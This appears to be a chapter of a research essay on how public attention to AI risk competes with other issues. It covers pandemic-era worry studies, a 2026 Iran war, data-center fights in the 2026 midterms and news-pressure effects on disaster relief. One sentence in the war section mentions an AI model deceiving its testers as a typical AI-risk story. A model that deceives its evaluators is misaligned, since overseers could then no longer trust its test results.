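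The measured size of the war's gain also depends on the poll. In April, Napolitan News Service's *In Their Own Words* (2026) had Iran ahead of the economy as the issue voters named most. In May, the same series put Iran, foreign policy and war together at 24 percent, while Gallup's two war categories added up to 9 percent. A researcher using Napolitan's poll would conclude that the war had displaced other issues far more than one using Gallup's would.

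One can also ask whether the war narrowed the agenda as a whole. Camargo and colleagues propose a measure called the effective number of issues:

ENI = 2^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is issue i's share of all attention. Two issues with equal attention give an effective number of 2. If one of them gets 90 percent, the number falls to about 1.4, closer to the value of 1 for a single issue.

The formula gives about 15 effective issues in February and 18 in April when applied to the problems that at least half a percent of people named in Gallup's polls, excluding "other". Treating all the economic answers as one issue gives between 10 and 11 in both months. The war did not narrow the agenda by either count. Mentions of the war grew from almost nothing while mentions of a much larger issue fell, which left attention more evenly spread by the first count and about as even as before by the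 second.

The share of people naming technology in Gallup's polls rose from under half a percent in February to 1 percent in April, when the share naming the war peaked. This doesn't show that the war drew no attention away from AI, because a drop from so low a share would be hard to detect. Immigration lost 45 percent of its share between February and April. If technology had started at 0.4 percent and lost the same proportion, it would have fallen from about five people in a sample of 1,200 to about three, which is too small a change to appear in Gallup's table.

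### Attention and worry during the pandemic

Psychologists distinguish two hypotheses, because people can stop talking about a threat without becoming less afraid of it. According to the finite pool of worry hypothesis, which Elke Weber developed in the 1990s to explain changes in environmental concern, people have a limited emotional capacity for worry, so worrying more about one threat makes them worry less about others. The finite pool of attention hypothesis is the same idea applied to what people notice, think about and discuss. Researchers could test both during the COVID-19 pandemic, because it was a huge new threat that arrived within weeks and had nothing to do with whether climate change was getting better or worse.

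*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, by Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, including Weber (2020), compares the two most directly. The researchers followed six cities in the United States, Italy and China from December 2019 to August 2020 and compared daily COVID-19 cases with 17.6 million tweets, 82,000 news articles and about 20,000 survey responses. About 15,000 of the responses came from surveys repeated over time, and the rest from a representative American sample in April 2020.

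When COVID-19 got more attention on Twitter and in the news, climate change and terrorism got less. But people whose worry about COVID-19 increased tended to become more worried about climate change as well. The journal version of this research, *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023), concludes that there may be a finite pool of attention, but that the evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

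The survey regressions in the supplement to *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* show weaker results than this summary suggests. Each coefficient in the table is the change associated with a one-unit rise in the logarithm of daily cases.

| Issue | Worry | Discussion | Thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Jobs | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Climate change | 0.01 | −0.004 (not significant) | −0.01 |
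| Terrorism | 0.001 (not significant) | −0.01 | −0.02 |

People said they thought slightly less about climate change as cases rose, with no clear change in how much they discussed it. Worry about climate change rose, but only a sixth as much as worry about the economy. Worry about terrorism stayed flat in these results, although the study's summary reports an increase. The safest reading is that worry about the two unrelated threats did not fall. There is weaker support for the claim that one worry increases another, because someone having a bad month might rate every worry higher on a questionnaire even if the worries don't affect each other.

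*Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result from Britain. The study surveyed 2,777 people in April 2019 and 1,858 of them again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Three of its four measures of how serious people considered climate change did not change significantly. The fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. In the second survey, 55 percent considered climate change the bigger threat to the world's future, compared with 33 percent for COVID-19. Nearly equal shares named each as the bigger threat to the United Kingdom.

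The same researchers found that the share of UK tweets containing the word "climate" averaged 0.145 percent in the year to February 2020 and 0.064 percent from March to August, a fall of 56 percent. The highest monthly share in the later period was below the lowest in the earlier one.

Evensen and colleagues asked mostly about beliefs, and they acknowledge that questions about feelings might give a different answer. Believing that climate change is serious takes no effort, so the belief may survive a crisis more easily than being upset about it. They also note that earlier research found climate concern fell in the recession after 2008. They suggest the result was different in 2020 because climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. If familiarity protects a concern, concern about AI could be more fragile in the next crisis than climate concern was in 2020,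 because it is newer.

The largest fall in attention was on Facebook. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, analysed every link that American users shared from August 2019 to December 2020. Sharing of climate content fell by 80 percent as COVID-19 spread in spring 2020, recovered briefly during record wildfires and droughts in the autumn, and then fell again.

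Competition for attention may not explain all of these losses. In the British data, only 1.5 percent of tweets contained the word "covid". If they had displaced every other subject in equal proportion, climate's share would have fallen from 0.145 to about 0.143 percent. Many people wrote "coronavirus" or "lockdown" instead, so the true share of pandemic tweets was higher, but nowhere near half of all tweets. Either the pandemic competed mainly with other public issues, and much less with subjects such as sport and family life, or there was less climate news to share. The second explanation is plausible because lockdowns also stopped the marches that had put climate change in the news in 2019. A war or recession would not stop AI companies from releasing products or having accidents in the same way, so the pandemic figures may overstate how much attention AI would lose.

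Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, argue that worry is finite as well as attention. Their evidence is that climate tweets from 2019 to 2021 became less negative and contained less fear and anger as COVID-19 cases and deaths rose. But they measured only the tone of the climate tweets that people still wrote. If the most frightened climate activists spent the spring of 2020 tweeting about hospitals instead, the remaining climate tweets would be calmer even if every activist was as worried as before. Asking people how worried they are, as Sisco and colleagues did, avoids this problem, though it has the weaknesses of any questionnaire.

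War may reduce climate worry more than the pandemic did. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* (2025), a review of research on young people's mental health, describes the evidence for a finite pool of worry as mixed and cites work in which climate worry fell during armed conflicts.

### When issues displace each other and when they rise together

A very large event displaces other issues most in its first days or weeks, and the public may narrow its focus more than journalists do. *Quantifying time-dependent Media Agenda and Public Opinion by topic modeling* (Pinto, Albanese and colleagues, 2018) compared 11,815 political articles from four Argentine news outlets with Google searches and tweets on the same seven topics over three months in 2017. On a scale where 1 means perfectly even attention, the articles scored 0.85 and the public's searches and tweets about 0.73. On the days of the primary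 and general elections, almost all of these searches were about the elections. These spikes were brief, so a bill that takes three months to pass would survive several of them if no vote fell on one of those days.

The start of the Iran war shows which issues lose attention in a longer crisis. In *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media?*, Kalashi, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2026) used 645.5 million reposts to follow users of the social network Bluesky from September 2025 to August 2026. A language model sorted the posts into five groups: the Iran war, Israel and Palestine, Russia and Ukraine, other politics, and everything else. Unlike Zhu and Gallup, they could see what the same people did before and after the war began.

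Users who reposted more about Iran also reposted more about Israel and Palestine, with little sign that one replaced the other. Other politics and non-political subjects lost share of users' attention more consistently. The results for Russia and Ukraine were mixed. Among people whose conflict reposts had been mainly about Ukraine, nearly half switched to being mainly about Iran in the first three months. That figure exaggerates the loss because it compares only the three conflicts. Someone who reposted as much about Ukraine as before would still count as having switched if they reposted even more about Iran. Total reposting about Ukraine stayed fairly stable.

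Attention to conflict also grew. Many people who had shown little interest in any of the three conflicts began to repost about them, though some earlier participants dropped out. By the summer, part of the shift had reversed, and more users were again focused mainly on Ukraine or on Israel and Palestine. Bluesky's users are not typical of the public, and a repost takes less commitment than a vote or a letter to Congress. But the study makes it hard to defend a strict zero-sum view, in which every minute spent on a new war must come from time spent on an old issue.

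Whether an issue gains attention from a major event seems to depend less on the size of the event than on whether people can easily discuss the event without mentioning the issue. Israel was a party to both of the conflicts that gained attention together on Bluesky. Unemployment and the economy gained attention with COVID-19 because the pandemic was closing businesses, while climate change and terrorism lost it. In 1990, the recession gained attention from war news that mentioned the economy, while the deficit lost attention to the same war.

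Similarity alone doesn't protect an issue from losing attention to another. The war in Ukraine is more like the war with Iran than a tax dispute is, yet many of the people who followed Ukraine most closely shifted their focus to Iran. People who follow wars may treat a new one as a substitute for the last, unless the two are part of the same story. AI risk could lose attention in the same way to another frightening new technology or a pandemic, since these could interest the same people.

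Competing issues reduce attention to a concern more than they reduce worry about it, at least when the concern is well established. A war could therefore halve the number of articles about AI but barely change the share of people who think AI is dangerous. Counts of articles or posts would then exaggerate the change in what people think.

A larger issue can draw attention toward AI or away from it, depending on whether people discussing that issue have a reason to mention AI. In the Bluesky study, most posts about AI would belong to the two groups that lost share, other politics and non-political subjects. But a post about AI software choosing targets in Iran would probably count as being about the war. A researcher who tracked AI as a separate topic would then record a loss even while some users were reading about AI in posts about Iran.

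## Attaching AI to a larger issue: data centers in the 2026 midterms

In 2026, Americans who were angry about their electricity bills had a reason to talk about AI. Technology companies were building data centers, warehouses of computers that train and run AI models and use enormous amounts of electricity. Candidates in much of the country campaigned against them, and on November 3 voters favored limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local contests. Some supporters of stricter AI rules treat the election as proof that tying AI to a larger issue can win it public attention. The campaign drew attention to data centers, but it is harder to establish how much it drew to AI risk.

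### Three ways to attach an issue

Promoters can attach an issue to a more prominent one by taking advantage of a dramatic event, as scientists who warned about global warming did in the summer of 1988. In 1992, the sociologist Sheldon Ungar called the public reaction a "social scare" and argued that the issue later lost standing as demands for action weakened. A blackout during a heatwave in a region full of data centers could draw similar attention to AI, but promoters can't choose when such an event happens or how long people remember it.

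They can also join two problem definitions, so that people who already accept one see the other as part of the same fight. David Snow and colleagues called this "frame bridging" in *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (1986), a study of how social movements recruit. The term refers to linking two ways of seeing a problem that are ideologically compatible but have no organised connection yet. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) does this by placing the opposition to data centers within the older struggle against environmental racism. It traces the opposition largely to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged pollution from a facility of Elon Musk's company xAI. Someone who has spent years fighting a polluting factory can see data centers as part of that struggle without holding any view of AI.

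The remaining method is to add a demand to a campaign about another issue. A candidate running on the cost of living can promise a pause on data centers without changing her explanation of high prices. The promise is easy to add, but she can also easily drop it after the election.

Campaigners in the 2026 midterms linked data centers to the cost of living. When they mentioned AI, they linked it to data centers, so AI was tied to the cost of living only indirectly. The link to catastrophic AI risk was even less direct.

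### From wells and farmland to electricity bills

Two years before the midterms, few people had heard of a data center. *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm* (Levy, 2026) describes how this changed. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 set off demand for computing power, and developers went further into rural America to find large tracts of land. Five companies expected to spend more than $700 billion on American data centers in 2026. Conservative farmers and ranchers were on the same side as left-leaning environmental groups because both worried about water, pollution and shrinking farmland.

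In New Mexico, Oracle and OpenAI were building Project Jupiter, a $165 billion complex near the Mexican border. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, challenged the state's approval of wells that would supply the complex with millions of gallons of water. A Republican candidate for the county commission, a water rights lawyer from a pecan-farming family, said local farmers were worried too.

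Water and farmland matter most to people who live near a project, but everyone cares about electricity bills. A new data center may need new power lines and substations, and if a utility spreads that cost over all its customers, even a family a hundred miles away may pay more. An organiser in northern Florida told Capital B that when he asked people on their doorsteps about their problems, they almost always mentioned utility bills and data centers. In the public-arenas model's terms, data centers had moved from an issue of surplus compassion to a master status concern, one that affects people directly.

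Tax breaks for data centers added corporate influence as a campaign theme. Heatmap's *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026) reports that many Democratic ads connected the Republican tax law to lower taxes on data centers, or alleged that Republicans held stock in the developers or took their donations. In Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), the Democratic consultant Larry Huynh said the election was about "costs and corruption". Data centers suited both themes, since their builders got tax breaks while voters paid more for power. They were also easier to show on television than an AI model, because a camera crew could film a huge building next to a farm.

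The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group run by former Democratic staffers, counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with paid messages about holding technology companies accountable, according to Heatmap. These included 74 percent of the House seats that the Democrats' campaign committee most wanted to flip. KSL's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) reports over $380 million in television advertising that mentioned data centers, while Newsweek says the Democratic side spent $140 million on advertising against them. The figures may not conflict, since the first could include any advertisement that mentioned data centers, whichever side paid for it.

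President Trump defended data centers through most of the midterm campaign. In August he wrote that communities would refuse them only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor". But days before the election he called on AI companies to pay affected communities a "dividend", as Truthout's *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) reports.

### Ohio, Texas and South Carolina

Ohio's Senate race came closest to being about data centers. The Democrat Sherrod Brown called the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers", and said in one advertisement that Husted had given $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires. According to Truthout, the Republicans' Senate campaign committee called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck" in an internal memo and said they were hurting him more than anything else in the race.

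Husted tried to respond with the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill about who pays for the grid upgrades that data centers need. *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities* (Trish, 2026) reports that the House passed it 417 to 3. The bill would have required states only to consider making data centers pay, and the Senate version failed partly because some supporters of tighter rules wanted it to go further. Brown won 50 percent to 45.1 percent (Fox 2 Detroit, *How data centers lost in the midterm elections*, 2026).

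In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott changed his position on data centers during the campaign. He had called the state the "epicenter of AI development" in 2025, but in September 2026 he stopped new data center permits until the state's grid operator had audited the existing applications, according to The Daily Upside's *The Lone Star State of Data Centers After Historic Texas Midterms*. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called this a pause "in name only", and the advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some permits. Hinojosa proposed a moratorium until the legislature met in January to pass protections for residents, according to Foxhall (2026) in *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused*. She won, ending decades of Republican control.

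South Carolina was the biggest surprise of the three, because Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, ran ads that called the Republican senator Darline Graham "Data Center Darline" and presented her as more interested in the president's data centers than in the cost of living. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Building the Future, a political committee with links to the AI industry, put $4.8 million into the race in the final weeks, mostly too late to change much if the race had already turned. Andrews also campaigned for phone-free schools and more protection for children online, so technology was a larger part of her platform than the nickname suggests.

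The industry and its investors spent far more nationally. According to Miller and colleagues, the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz contributed $116 million, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife contributed $50 million, with most of each sum going to Republicans. Elon Musk spent about $224 million in Texas alone, but he supports Republicans for many reasons besides protecting the AI industry, so his spending is a poor measure of the industry's effort to protect itself.

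Two networks of political committees fought each other over AI in several primaries. Leading the Future, which Andreessen and Brockman helped fund, opposes strict regulation, while Public First, which has ties to the AI company Anthropic, supports it. Both mostly stayed out of the general election, and many of the candidates they did support were in safe seats. Their win rates are therefore weak evidence of what voters think of AI.

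The primary defeat of Alex Bores is more informative. Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on the safety of the most capable AI models, ran for the House in the spring, and the industry spent heavily against him. His record on AI safety did not protect him the way opposition to data centers seemed to protect candidates in November. His defeat doesn't prove that voters rejected safety rules, because a primary has many candidates and its result has many causes.

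### What voters approved on the local ballots

The local results look more decisive than the candidate races because people voted only on data centers. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) classifies all 41 measures, which the table below groups by type.

| Type of measure and result | Number | States |
|---|---|---|
| Full bans, approved | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
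| Partial bans, approved | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Six-month moratoriums, approved | 3 | Maine |
| Rules on zoning, voter approval or finance, approved | 5 | Ohio (4), Wisconsin |
| Non-binding statements against data centers, approved | 2 | Illinois |
| Proposals to rezone land or permit development, defeated | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada |
| Non-binding statements in favour, defeated | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio |
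| Review requirement for new developments, defeated | 1 | North Dakota |

Only five places voted for a complete ban. Eight of the 11 Ohio municipal bans that Truthout describes as outright were partial. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) explains that the bans in Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, for instance, cover data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. A limit like that could exempt a hospital's data center and still stop a large AI campus.

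The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that favours light regulation of AI, cautions against treating these votes as a national verdict, because the measures were concentrated in Ohio and varied from bans to zoning rules. It thinks local communities should decide whether to accept or refuse a project, but objects to using their votes to argue for a national ban.

Cato wrongly says that 21 of the measures that passed to restrict data centers were in Ohio. In Bonatesta's classification, Ohio had 15 approved limits and six defeated proposals in favour of development, four of which concerned separate pieces of land in one town, Wilmington. The correction supports Cato's broader point, because it makes the results look even less like 41 similar decisions.

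The voters were also few. In *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, Slade, Stockton and colleagues count 265,967 votes on the local limits, 77 percent of them for restrictions. That is less than 0.3 percent of the more than 100 million Americans who vote in a typical recent midterm. These voters lived in places where a project or an organised opposition had already put the question on the ballot. Elsewhere the result might be less lopsided, but a majority would probably still favour restrictions, since 76 percent of voters in NBC's national exit poll said they would oppose a new data center in their community.

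The only proposed restriction to be defeated was in Harwood, North Dakota, which has about 800 residents and already had a data center under way. Its leaders argued successfully that the restriction would cut local revenue and discourage development, which suggests that these concerns can change people's minds.

### Whether data centers decided races

Democrats gained almost everywhere, so it is hard to credit any single issue. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, gives them 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats, with some votes still uncounted. They had also gained a net 262 state legislative seats by November 5, and Bonatesta reports that Republicans had not gained seats in any chamber. Boondoggle's *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* (2026), which is sympathetic to opponents of data centers, lists high prices, the war in Iran with its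 effect on gas prices, and the usual midterm losses of the president's party as other reasons to expect a Democratic victory. These would have hurt Republicans even in states without data centers.

The Texas results show how hard it is to isolate the effect of data centers. Democrats won or led in every statewide race there, according to The Daily Upside. Bryce's *Voters Hammer Data Centers. Rejections Hit 363* reports that James Talarico won the Senate seat by 1.4 million votes. Talarico also wanted restrictions on data centers, so his race isn't a clean comparison with Hinojosa's. But any explanation of the statewide results must also cover offices with no say over data centers. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that Abbott might have done better if he had turned against data centers earlier. But given the size of the defeat,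 even Steinhauser found it hard to say that Abbott would have won.

Newsweek had scored every member of Congress on AI policy, from 1 for a sceptic to 5 for a "booster", and after the election it reported that the boosters were the most likely to lose. Its Senate figure is inconsistent, because it gives "two of the five" defeated Republican senators as 60 percent rather than 40. The 60 percent would be right if it included Graham, whom the article mentions separately because of AI-industry donations rather than an AI policy score. Ashley Hinson of Iowa, one of the two boosters it names, was a House member running for a retiring senator's seat, so she may not belong in a count of defeated senators.

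Newsweek's House figure of 87 percent is arithmetically correct (13 of 15), but it dates from the day after the election and covers only some of the losses. Democrats won 215 House seats in 2024, so 259 would be a net gain of 44.

The larger problem is that Newsweek doesn't report how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were boosters. If 180 of about 220 House Republicans had booster scores, a random group of 15 would contain about 12 boosters, and 13 would be unremarkable. The figure of 180 is a plausible guess, because the average Republican in Congress scored 3.64 on data centers, which Newsweek classes as leaning toward the boosters. If most House Republicans were boosters, most of those who lost would probably be boosters too, even if data centers had no effect on the results.

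Counting only the winners creates the same problem in reverse. Slade and colleagues found at least 47 successful congressional candidates who had supported a federal moratorium, 17 of whom took a seat from the Republicans. Without knowing how many supporters of a moratorium lost, nobody can tell whether the position helped. Trish, a political scientist, makes this objection to the evidence in general. She adds that voters who call data centers important haven't said which side they are on.

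Comparing similar places is more promising. Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 1,540 counties in 16 states by Humans First, a conservative AI safety group. Counties with large data centers moved 2.2 percentage points further toward the Democrats than other counties in the same states. The pattern held in 25 of the 27 races for governor and senator the group examined.

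The group then looked at counties that Trump had won by at least 20 points in 2024. Where developers had proposed a data center but not yet built it, the extra shift was 1.1 points after adjustments for past voting, population, race and whether the county was rural. In the strongly Republican counties that already had one, the Republican vote fell by an additional 1.1 percent, while the Democratic vote did not change significantly. One explanation is that some Republicans stayed home or skipped the race rather than switching parties.

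Humans First, which campaigns on AI, acknowledges in its memo that the results show an association, not a cause. Developers don't choose counties at random, and whatever attracts them, such as cheap land near a growing suburb, could also be changing how people vote. Even if data centers did cause the extra 2.2-point shift, and every county in Ohio had a large one, the shift would not have changed the winner there, because Brown won by 4.9 points. If the 2.2 points refer to the Democratic share of the vote and not to the margin between the parties, the margin would have moved by 4.4 points, which is still not enough.

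However, the county comparison can't detect an effect that was the same everywhere. Voters in counties without a data center saw the same ads and may have had the same increase in their power bills. If the ads and bills turned voters against Republicans statewide, counties with and without data centers would both have shifted, and the difference between them would understate the total effect.

Surveys can detect a statewide effect, but it is hard to separate from party loyalty. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults by researchers who argue that the two results are related. Among people who opposed data centers in their community, 48 percent intended to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25 percent for the Republican. The association remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology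 and demographics. But a single survey can't show which view came first. Someone who had already decided to vote against Republicans might have turned against data centers because Trump kept praising them.

Concern about AI and data centers was widespread, and the heavy local campaigns in Ohio and Texas don't seem to have added much to it. In exit polls reported by the Cato Institute, 55 percent of voters in Ohio and 57 percent in Texas called the issue a crucial or major factor, compared with 53 percent in Mississippi and 56 percent nationally.

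Few people named AI and data centers as their top issue. Cato cites an October poll by *The New York Times* and Siena in which less than 1 percent of the electorate called them the most important issue in their vote for Congress. It also cites a recent Gallup poll in which they ranked tenth of eleven issues, ahead of only climate change. Heatmap concludes that data centers probably didn't flip many votes, though it acknowledges that Democrats featured them prominently in their attacks.

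On this evidence, Republicans may well have lost a point or two in some places because of data centers, but there is no good reason to think data centers decided the races in Ohio or Texas. Politicians may act as if they did. The Republican memo about Husted predicted that if he lost and data centers got the blame, politicians across the country would avoid the next data center. Trish thinks it matters little whether the story is accurate, because people will accept it and that will affect policy anyway. She expects many presidential candidates in both parties to emphasise their support for restrictions in 2028.

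### Whether the anger extends to dangerous models

People can oppose a data center because of what it is used for or because of how it affects the neighbourhood. The August survey asked people to give their reasons in their own words. Environmental damage came up in 28 percent of answers, harm to quality of life in 15 percent and utility costs in 10 percent. Broad distrust of AI and the industry accounted for 13 percent, including one person who wanted AI better regulated and proven safe before any massive deployment. Only some of the people who distrust AI will be thinking of catastrophic risk.

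These reasons matter because a company can remove several of them without changing its models. Suppose a developer pays for all its own power, recycles its water, builds a wall against the noise and sends every household in town a cheque. That would satisfy a neighbour who objected to her electricity bill, but it wouldn't address the concerns of one who thinks that AI systems may escape human control.

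Many strategists believe the local complaints express a wider unease. In Jacobson's *Ballot box uprising reveals 'thorny issue' likely to aggravate GOP for years*, Joseph Lopez, a Republican strategist in Texas, calls data centers a "concrete local embodiment of the broader AI anxiety". Steinhauser told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers represent fears of losing jobs as well as rising energy prices. Both claims fit the link CBS News found between pessimism about AI and opposition to data centers. But people can be pessimistic about AI because of lost jobs, cheating at school or fake videos, so the link is weak evidence of what they think about rules for dangerous models.

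Voters in Emerson's September poll rated "AI regulation" above data centers, which suggests that support for AI rules doesn't depend on the data center issue. This is encouraging for advocates of regulation, but it doesn't show that anger about data centers created the support.

To test that, a pollster could ask people whether they oppose a local data center and whether the government should be able to stop the release of a dangerous model. The pollster could then tell a random half of them that the company will pay all the electricity costs, and ask everyone both questions again. If opposition to the data center fell in that half while support for the safety rule stayed the same, the two views would be largely separate. Advocates could still win people over on both, but they would need different arguments for each.

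A few candidates did link the subjects. Miller and colleagues report that Manny Rutinel won Colorado's 8th congressional district after making his support for state AI laws central to his campaign. Andrews combined her attack on data centers with protections for children online. Both candidates benefited from a national swing toward their party, so their results don't isolate the effect of these positions. Laws about AI or children's use of technology also don't necessarily address catastrophic risk.

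Brad Carson, who leads Public First, sees a stronger connection. He says the way AI safety resonates with voters is a litmus test for 2028 that will force politicians in both parties to take a critical position on technology. He cites Graham's defeat, which he says shows that "being pro-data center can't help you". But that lesson is about data centers, and a politician could accept it without supporting any rule on AI models.

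Advocates who care most about catastrophic risk also face the objection that frightening stories about the future distract people from current harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them much more.

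This agrees with the pandemic research, in which worry about one threat didn't seem to reduce worry about another. It suggests that a campaigner against data centers could mention loss of control without making her audience care less about their bills. But the experiments only measured what people felt after reading headlines, and they don't show that concern about immediate harms spreads to catastrophic ones. Advocates would need it to spread if they want to use data centers to introduce people to AI risk. A 30-second advertisement also has room for only one or two points.

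### The costs of attachment

The most immediate drawback is that the larger issue tends to determine the remedy. The November measures dealt with land, power, the size of buildings and who approves them. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) lists electrical demand, scale, community input and local incentives among voters' main concerns, and advises developers on how to meet them. Fox 2 Detroit reports that OpenAI responded within two days of the election by promising to pay the full cost of its electricity and infrastructure, which it could do without changing the models it trains.

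Advocates reply that limiting data centers does limit AI, because companies need computing power to train more capable systems. This is true in principle, but the effect depends on how much construction stops and whether it moves elsewhere. Analysts at the bank Jefferies expected Hinojosa's victory to raise costs in Texas more than it would restrict building. Dan Ives of Yorkville Ives forecast that 10 percent of the 800 to 1,000 data centers planned nationally "will not happen now". Bryce argues that the opposition is real but isn't stopping the expansion, and the Cato Institute notes that Google has announced a $15 billion data center expansion in Malaysia. A local limit on megawatts also applies equally to all computing, including streaming video as well as dangerous models.

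The campaign over data centers elected people who might go further on AI. Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus in the House, called on the new majority to protect "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires", and wants the heads of AI companies to testify. Senator Ed Markey has promised subpoenas. Hearings would at least give researchers who worry about dangerous models a place to speak. But members who won on electricity prices will face the most pressure to act on those prices, and may feel they have kept their promise once data centers pay for their own power.

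Attaching AI safety to opposition to data centers can also alienate people who want data centers. A Republican senator might worry about AI systems that could help build weapons, but want a data center in her state for the jobs and taxes. If AI safety comes to mean opposing data centers, she has to give up one of these positions. In Newsweek's scorecard, Republicans and Democrats in Congress had similar average scores on AI safety, regulation, national security and jobs, and party predicted a member's position only on data centers. Tying the subjects together could spread the partisan division over data centers to issues on which the parties are still close.

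Advocates answer that data centers divide politicians far more than voters. In the August survey, 52 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats opposed a data center in their community. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, signed a law in May to protect residents from the effects of large data centers, and the conservative group Humans First is using the issue to pressure other conservatives. The coalition is broader than most, but it may not stay that way, because most of the candidates who won on the issue were Democrats and the president remains its best-known opponent.

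The last drawback is that attention to AI may fade with the larger issue. If electricity prices fell, or companies paid enough to satisfy their neighbours, candidates would have less reason to mention data centers and still less to mention AI. Some of the restrictions are also temporary. Maine's three moratoriums last six months, and Hinojosa presented hers as lasting until the legislature acts.

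Advocates can argue that some gains would remain after public attention fades. National Law Review notes that rules adopted at the ballot box can be more durable than ordinances, and Downs expected agencies and programs created during a period of public enthusiasm to outlast it. More than 600 proposed data centers could also start new local disputes, giving journalists reasons to return to the subject. Christopher Lee, a Democratic consultant in Nevada, told Jacobson that the issue would last another two or three election cycles "if the industry doesn't deal with it". If companies do deal with it by paying for their own power and water, advocates mainly concerned about dangerous models would have to hold people's attention without the issue of utility bills.

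## War as a rival and as a carrier

A war may begin without warning and fill the news the same evening, and people who want attention for AI risk can do little about it. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026 is the most direct test of how a war affects attention to AI. Older evidence, from television news and from polls after September 11, 2001, is more informative about how much a war can displace other issues and for how long.

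### Why wars make news

Fighting produces new events every day, so reporters don't have to find a fresh angle on an old story. They can film explosions and soldiers and attend official briefings, and their viewers may have relatives in uniform or notice the price of gas. AI risk seldom offers any of this. When researchers find that a model has deceived its testers, they usually have only a written report to show a television producer.

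*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) lists the two heaviest news days of each year from 1968 to 2003, measured by the minutes American networks gave their top three stories. By a rough count, 18 of the 72 days were about an invasion, a military strike or some other turn in a war. Most of these came when fighting began or ended. American troops were in Vietnam for the first five years of the list, but only three of the days were about the war itself: a halt to the bombing in 1968, and the cease-fire and the return of prisoners in 1973. A fourth was about an anti-war demonstration.

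A new war therefore dominates the news more reliably than one that drags on. Other events can still draw more coverage, since the list also includes the O.J. Simpson verdict, Princess Diana's death and two New York blackouts.

### How unrelated news cost disaster victims their relief

In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people. The same day, a student shot six classmates at a high school near Atlanta, a month after the Columbine massacre. The networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the American government sent the storm's victims no relief. A year earlier, on a quieter news day, a storm of similar size in India had received both coverage and relief.

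Eisensee and Strömberg studied 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries from 1968 to 2002 to see whether this was a pattern. The American government sent relief to 19 percent of them, and network news covered roughly a tenth. Comparing covered disasters with uncovered ones would show little about whether coverage leads to aid, because severe disasters attract more of both. Officials may also tip off journalists about disasters they already plan to help with.

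The researchers needed something that changed the coverage of a disaster but had nothing to do with how bad it was. They used the Olympic Games and a measure they call news pressure, the number of minutes the networks gave their top three stories, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster. Their model has two equations:

news* = β₁(news pressure) + β₂(Olympics) + β₀θ + ω

relief* = α₁(news) + α₀θ + ε

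news* is how newsworthy a disaster is to the networks, and relief* is how strong the case for aid looks to officials. A disaster gets coverage when news* is above zero, and relief when relief* is above zero. θ stands for the controls, such as deaths, the type of disaster, the country, the month and the year, while ω and ε stand for unobserved factors. If busy news days reduce coverage, β₁ and β₂ should be negative. The coefficient of interest, α₁, is the effect of coverage on relief, estimated using only the differences in coverage that came from the Olympics and news pressure.

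When the top three stories ran 2.4 minutes longer than usual, a disaster's chance of coverage fell by 4 percentage points and its chance of relief by 3. During the Olympics, the chance of coverage fell by about 5 points and the chance of relief by about 6. A disaster during the Olympics had to kill three times as many people to have the same chance of relief as one on an ordinary day. When news pressure was highest, a disaster had to kill almost six times as many people to have the same chance of relief as when it was lowest.

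News coverage made the most difference to disasters that the networks covered only when little else was happening. It raised their chance of relief by an estimated 68 percentage points, whereas the average increase over all disasters was probably no more than 16 points. The 68-point estimate has a standard error of 25 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 points to nearly 100. The estimate based on the Olympics alone is 110 points, which is more than a probability can rise. The finding that coverage made relief more likely is credible, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

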